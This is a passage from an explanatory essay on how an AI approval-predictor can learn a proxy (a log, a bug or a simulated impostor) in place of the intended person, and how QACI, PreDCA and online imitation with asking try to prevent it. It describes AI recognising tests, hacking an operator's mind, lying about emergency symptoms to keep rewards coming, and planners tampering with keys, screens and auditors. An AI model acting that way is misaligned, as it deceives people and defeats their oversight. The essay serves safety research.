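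If the predictor matches Alice on 33 of the 37 plans in both versions, and on a similar share of the plans where her colleagues agree with her, neither the log nor the average reviewer explains its accuracy well. If it does no better than the model trained on Bob's log, it has learned little that is specific to Alice.

The company can test for surface features in the same way, by making a plan's summary longer, more confident or more flattering to Alice's known opinions. It has to show Alice both versions, because flattery may sway her too. If her verdict changes, an accurate prediction should change as well.

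Passing the test would rule out only the substitutes that the test could expose. It would be weak evidence against faults that nobody has noticed. The random sample might reveal one, but if a fault affects one plan in 1,000, the company would need to sample about 3,000 plans for a 95% chance of including at least one example. A model that tracks a substitute could also pass if it recognized the test.

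## Ways to tie the prediction to the intended person

Tests like these can find a substitute only after training has produced it, and only if the company knows where to look. Researchers have also proposed ways to settle the target in advance, by limiting what the predictor may learn and when it may act without Alice, or by defining Alice mathematically.

### Constraining what the predictor learns

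In the essay on the strawberry and the button, Yudkowsky also sketched remedies. In one, the AI learns a direct relation between what is on the pedestal and the label, and the designers exclude any relation that runs through the labelling process, including the AI's model of User2 and the force on the button. He thought the machine learning of the time could make a start on this.

The permitted explanation has to go through Alice's mind, so the rule would exclude only the keyboard, the software and the script. The company could make the model of her judgment as detailed as necessary and connect it to the label with a single error rate. The predictor then couldn't include a model of the ampersand bug, no matter how many bits that would save.

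Yudkowsky objects that the AI may bring back the forbidden explanation in a permitted form. It might attribute ever more complicated properties to the object on the pedestal, until those properties amount to a model of User2. Alice's predictor could easily do this by concluding that she dislikes ampersands. This explanation fits the labels as well as the bug does, takes about as many bits to describe, and obeys the rule because it is formally a claim about her taste.

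Yudkowsky doesn't consider the problem hopeless. An algorithm might detect when a model of the object starts to include facts about the observer, or might be under strong pressure to keep all such facts in one place. Designers might also stop the concept from growing more complex once the AI has learned it well enough. That limit works better for the concept of a strawberry than for Alice's judgment, which may take many thousands of bits to describe. A limit loose enough for her judgment also leaves room for a 50-bit quirk of the software. Yudkowsky suggests testing such ideas on a toy model in which the observer makes regular mistakes and the AI can press the button itself. The test phase would add new regularities and new ways to reach the button, to imitate an AI that becomes more capable.

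Another remedy, conservatism, keeps the AI close to cases that people have approved. If every strawberry in training came from a supermarket, the AI buys the same brand from the same supermarket. Alice's company would accept only plans that resemble those she has approved, which would probably exclude moving the records to a server that approves everything. But somebody has to define resemblance, and a plan with one unacceptable clause can closely resemble an approved one. The company also loses most of the benefit of a planner that can devise new plans.

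The AI could also ask which concept the designers meant, which Yudkowsky calls ambiguity identification. He warns that it has to ask in words or describe a hypothetical case in detail, because an experiment on the real button always supports the interpretation that the button is what matters. For Alice's company, the question could be "If Alice types 'approve' and the software stores 'reject', which should I predict?" A single answer distinguishes two concepts that fit all 10,000 faultless labels equally well. However, the AI must be able to describe both concepts, and the designers have to check that it uses the one they choose, which requires some success at eliciting latent knowledge. Asking may also fail to expose an impostor, since it has no reason to include itself among the options.

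### Asking Alice when the leading models disagree

Another approach is meant to keep the wrong models from determining any decisions, even if they survive training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that imitates a demonstrator (here, Alice) and asks for help when it is unsure.

1. It takes a list of possible models of Alice. Each has a prior weight, which it has updated by Bayes' rule on the choices Alice really made.
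2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers set.
3. For each available action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to Alice choosing it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder to ask Alice.

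In symbols, with the minimum taken over the kept models π,

$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi} \pi(a)$$

Suppose the company keeps two models, one giving a 90% probability that Alice would approve and the other 70%. The system approves or rejects on its own with the lower of the two probabilities the models give for that decision, so it approves with probability 70% and rejects with probability 10%. It asks Alice with the remaining 20% probability. If one model gives a 100% probability that she would approve and the other a 100% probability that she would reject, the lower probability is zero for both decisions and the system always asks her.

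This is a good defence against an impostor. Even if the impostor outweighs Alice by a million to one, as in the earlier example, the system keeps both models when α is one in ten million. When the impostor first departs from Alice's verdicts, the system sends the plan to her because the models disagree, and her answer eliminates the impostor. The impostor therefore gains nothing by timing its departure, although a million impostors could still waste a great deal of Alice's time.

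Cohen and colleagues prove several guarantees for a world that never resets, so that the system gets no second attempt at a decision. If *w* is the prior weight of the true model of Alice, that model stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. The expected amount of asking also has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t P_t(\text{ask})^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

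where |*A*| is the number of available actions. The system can therefore ask without end, but not at a constant rate. As long as the true model stays among the kept ones, the system's own choices converge to Alice's. An event that would be very unlikely if she made every decision also stays unlikely under the system, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. That bound tightens slowly, so a disaster that is a thousand times less likely under Alice isn't necessarily a thousand times less likely under the system.

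They illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Four yes-or-no features describe each restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of the agent. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the features are appearing with the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the system consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients need a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the system consulted the agent on about 4% of the recommendations.

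The theorem guarantees far less than this. With the α used in the example (10⁻¹⁴) and equal prior weights, the right-hand side of the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum on the left can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. Even if Alice's model starts with half the total weight, and the company accepts a one in 1,000 risk of losing it, the bound is nearly a trillion. At a million decisions a day, the company would need about 2,600 years to make that many. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance that the AI will ask few questions, and the evidence that it will is a toy example. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on *w* disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, which should raise the true model's weight quickly if the rival models often disagree with it.

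The safety guarantee also has conditions that are hard to meet. The true model has to be on the list, and α has to be well below that model's weight, which the designers don't know. Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate the weight, and they say a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator. If every kept model is wrong about Alice in the same way, their predictions match and the system doesn't ask.

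The method also doesn't help the system predict Alice rather than her log. On a plan with an ampersand, a model of her judgment and a model of the log disagree, so the system asks her. Alice approves, but the software stores "reject", and the correct model loses weight. In the paper, the demonstrator's answer is the action itself, with no software recording it in between. To copy this, the company would have to let Alice start or stop the plan herself and train on what she did.

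Consulting Alice on disputed plans doesn't bring back the earlier problem with employees' complaints, because the system selects the plans she sees using only its own models and a random draw, which add no hidden information about the plans. Alice may still judge differently if she knows that she sees only disputed plans.

### Safe eventually, or safe from the start

An earlier debate shows why it matters that the guarantees cover the system's whole lifetime. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen presented a reward-seeking agent that works in a sealed box with a human operator. He claimed that, given four assumptions, the agent would in the limit be "benign" and as intelligent as a human. He offered prizes for the best comments. Wei Dai won the largest for arguing that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. Christiano won two others, one for criticizing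 the simplicity prior in the proof and one for suggesting that such aliens could convert simple models of the world into fast approximations.

The comments changed the work. Cohen first replaced description length with the number of states in the machine that simulates the world. The version published in 2020 used an entirely different prior. It no longer needed two of the original assumptions, but it relied on a new one about how much space world-models require. The term "benign" became "unambitious" because the proof showed only an absence of ambitions outside the box.

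Christiano also argued that safety in the limit is easier to prove than it sounds. A leading model loses weight each time it makes a wrong prediction, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. This guarantee is of little use if one of those mistakes is irreversible. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous trial and error, and that the agent never gets to test predictions about actions it doesn't take. He accepted that the agent might not be benign for a period, though he couldn't think of a plausible model that would make it dangerous then.

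Dai raised a problem that no prior can solve. He asked whether the agent would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. He also imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", the agent says "no", because the operator would otherwise leave the room and the rewards would stop. Cohen granted that the operator must be able to reward a task without leaving. The agent can therefore learn to give answers that sound plausible to the operator, but not true answers to difficult questions. Likewise, an agent that worked for Alice's verdicts in such a box would be working for whatever she finds convincing.

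### Locating Alice through a unique file

Consultation relies on someone knowing where to find Alice. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) would define her location mathematically, so that the definition applies under any hypothesis about the world. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* gives the details. With Alice as the user, the procedure would go like this.

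1. A computer generates a large file of random data, called the question, and shows it to Alice. She spends a fixed period thinking and then saves a file of her own, the answer.
2. For each hypothesis about the laws and starting state of the universe, with more weight on simple ones, the AI looks for the question. It considers pairs of short, fast programs, one of which extracts the file from the state of the world while the other puts a different file of the same length in its place.
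3. It replaces the random data with a real request, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and considers how events would have continued.
4. It finds the answer file in that altered future and reads it as a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions. The answer may include a further question, so one hypothetical Alice can pass her notes to another.
5. It combines the scores from all the hypotheses and takes the action that it expects to score best.

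Nobody could carry out these calculations in full, so the AI would have to make good guesses about their result.

The random data serve as coordinates, not as information about Alice. One version of the plan uses a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, so the chance that another stretch of data matches it by accident is one in 2 to the power of eight billion. The procedure also settles how a hypothetical request reaches Alice, which was a difficulty for interventions without a coin. The request arrives exactly as the random file did, and the weighting favours altered worlds that share their past with the real one.

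A file that nobody could match by accident is still easy to copy. To stop attackers from producing their own copies, Leake and Persson have the AI prefer the matches closest in time to other large files that the designers create before and after the question. They also require the answer to carry a signature that the AI can't compute, perhaps because it takes a quantum computer and the AI has only ordinary ones. But the time rule compares matches within one hypothesis, so it doesn't seem to help against a hypothesis in which the only copy of the question is inside a simulation. In that case, the simulators determine what the answer file contains.

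Even without attackers, the procedure may fail to find the right data. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that the program for extracting a file would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the few successes produce a signal stronger than the noise. One critic suspected that the mathematics of the altered worlds was wrong, in which case better guesses by the AI would not help. Leake agreed that the definition might locate the wrong data or insert the new question in an unintended way.

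Other critics focused on long chains of questions. Millions of steps in, a hypothetical user might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard, and the AI would read the resulting gibberish as mathematics. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a chain of a million steps has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Leake suggested asking 1,000 copies of the user slightly different questions at each step and filtering their answers. She conceded that this probably wouldn't help if someone in one of the altered worlds built a hostile AI that took over the answer file.

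The AI must also act before it knows what its goal is. Leake expects it to guess that its user would dislike serious damage, and so to be careful. Critics found this safeguard unconvincing, and one worried that the AI would be too cautious to ever do anything. The plan also requires a way to give a powerful AI an exact mathematical goal, which nobody has.

QACI precisely identifies a file that Alice normally controls and defines her answer as whatever that file contains. It does not try to separate Alice from her record, so if the software garbles the file in the altered world, the garbled text is the correct output.

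### Identifying Alice as an agent close to the AI

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed looking for the person directly. Her three-step protocol, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which a hypothesis about the universe determines which programs are running there. Some of these programs are agents with goals, and Alice's mind would be one of them.

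1. In each hypothesis, the AI finds its precursors, which are the agents that could have acted in a way that kept it from existing.
2. It classifies them. If one is clearly neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI, the AI discards the whole hypothesis, since that precursor is probably running a simulation.
3. In the hypotheses that remain, it infers the goals of the human precursors and pursues a combination of them.

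Impostors who simulate Alice's office could have chosen not to, so the method counts them as precursors of any AI in that office and rules out their hypothesis. But the second step needs a reliable classifier of minds, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes her later version, which relies less on classification. The AI starts in a room with its user, Alice. She can read everything it outputs, and it can observe much of what she does, so each influences the other quickly and directly. No other agent has such a close relation to the AI early on. The AI keeps only the hypotheses in which exactly one agent fits this description. It then works from Alice as she was before it could affect her, so it has no incentive to change her. Because the theory treats her as a program, it also covers what she would do in situations that never occur.

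*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a problem similar to the one with the log. If designers connect sensors to a person's muscles, it is unclear whether the AI will learn a pointer to the muscles or to the sensors. The paper proposes a formal measure of agency, on which a program scores well if some goal, together with some beliefs about the world, concisely explains its behaviour. Alice should score well, unlike her logging software. A contrived goal such as "do exactly what Alice does" fails because it takes as many bits to state as it explains. The measure therefore avoids one of the odd readings in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, but it treats people as roughly rational, which is the kind of assumption Mindermann and Armstrong say observation can't supply.

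The defence against impostors rests on the conjecture that two agents reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, start with similar beliefs, share most of their evidence and reason in the way this theory describes. If the conjecture holds, the AI could believe in a simulation only if Alice, with the same evidence, would believe in it too. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says it is unclear whether humans are agents of the required kind. It also describes the whole protocol as informal and says that implementing it would first require years of basic theory.

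One critic asked whether simulators could add slight delays inside the simulated user's brain, so that the simulators would appear closer to the AI than the user does. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's responses to it, and that a slight delay would leave the user close enough to qualify. She worried more about a simulation with only a rough sketch of the user, because the sketch might not count as an agent.

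She has also considered a simpler scheme, which reserves one input channel for the person, such as their keystrokes or their Facebook posts. The AI then knows which data to treat as deliberate human actions, but someone can hijack the channel. Even with a reliable pointer to the person's brain, someone could hack the person. She suggests keeping the AI away from situations in which the channel stops meaning what the designers intended, rather than trying to define an unhacked human. One way is to quantilize imitation, which means choosing at random among the best few of the actions a person might plausibly take. If the AI chooses from the best 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be for a person. For example, if the chance that Alice's staff would propose the server that approves everything is one in a billion, the chance that the AI would propose it is at most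 one in ten million.

A more direct defence against the impostor would be a prior that gives simulations no weight. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a hypothetical field called metacosmology, which would study which simple laws of nature produce intelligent life, what the inhabitants would want and what resources they would have, in order to work out which simulations are likely. Designers could in principle use the results to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though Kosoy thinks this might be very difficult in practice. The research also carries a risk of blackmail by potential simulators, which people who understood them would have to commit in advance to refusing.

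### Securing the log

Alice's company can't use most of these ideas today, but it can improve its records. The simplest measure is to store each verdict twice, on systems that share no software. Suppose each system gets one verdict in 1,000 wrong, independently of the other. Over 10,000 verdicts, the two logs disagree about 20 times, and Alice can settle those cases in two days at ten a day. There is about a 1% chance that the logs share even one error. With a clean log, a model of the software's faults no longer predicts the log better than a model of Alice does. But if both systems use the same faulty script, they make the same mistakes, and comparing the logs won't reveal them.

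Authentication guards against false entries in the log. Alice could sign each verdict with a secret key on her own device, and the signature could cover the plan's full text, her exact words and the time. An intruder without the key couldn't add a verdict, and a bug couldn't copy an old verdict to a new plan without the mismatch showing. This also helps a predictor that conditions on a reply in the log. If Alice is consulted on one decision in 100 million, signatures that cut false entries from one in a million decisions to one in a trillion would raise the share of genuine replies from 1% to 99.99%. But a signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that Alice's screen displayed the plan correctly or that she wasn't under pressure.

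To audit a prediction, someone takes the plan to Alice, asks for her verdict in person and compares it with the prediction. The company should audit plans that its planner chooses as well as a random sample. In the earlier example of a planner that searched for profitable plans, auditing one plan it picked would have a 91% chance of finding the fault, while auditing ten random plans would have about a 1% chance. The company should finish auditing an irreversible plan before carrying it out.

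These measures should handle ordinary faults, which don't adapt to them. They are less reliable against a capable planner, because each safeguard adds a step it could tamper with between Alice's judgment and the signal it optimizes. If the predictor learns to forecast signed and audited approvals, the highest-scoring plans may include some that obtain Alice's key, alter what her screen shows or influence the auditor. Extra steps make such plans harder to carry out and easier to notice, so they help most against planners of moderate ability. Audit results are a more useful check if they are kept out of training, because the predictor then doesn't learn to anticipate them.

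The company can remove one incentive by requiring the predictor to forecast the verdict that Alice would sign before a plan begins. The plan then can't earn approval through its effects on the server, but it still can through its text. If a proposal hides a drawback or is exceptionally persuasive, the real Alice may sign "approve". Protecting the record can't prevent this, because the record is correct.

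| Proposal | Record instead of Alice | Simulated impostor | Unsuitable counterfactual Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid explanations through the labelling process | Excluded at first, but may return as a false belief about her taste | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Stay close to approved plans | Limits plans that tamper with the log | Limits the harm it can do | Keeps the questions ordinary |
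| Ask which concept the designers meant | Excluded if the AI can describe both concepts | Not addressed | The designers can specify her situation |
| Ask Alice when the models disagree | Not excluded if her answers pass through the log | Excluded if her model is on the list with enough weight | The real Alice answers disputed plans |
| QACI | Accepted by design | Partly addressed by timing and signatures | Specified by replacing one file, but strange after many steps |
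| PreDCA and its successor | Excluded if the AI can detect agents | Excluded if the classifier works or the conjecture holds | Covered by treating her as a program |
| Separate channels, signatures and audits | Excluded for ordinary faults, but not against a capable planner | Exposed only if an audit reaches the plan in time | Audits show what the real Alice says |
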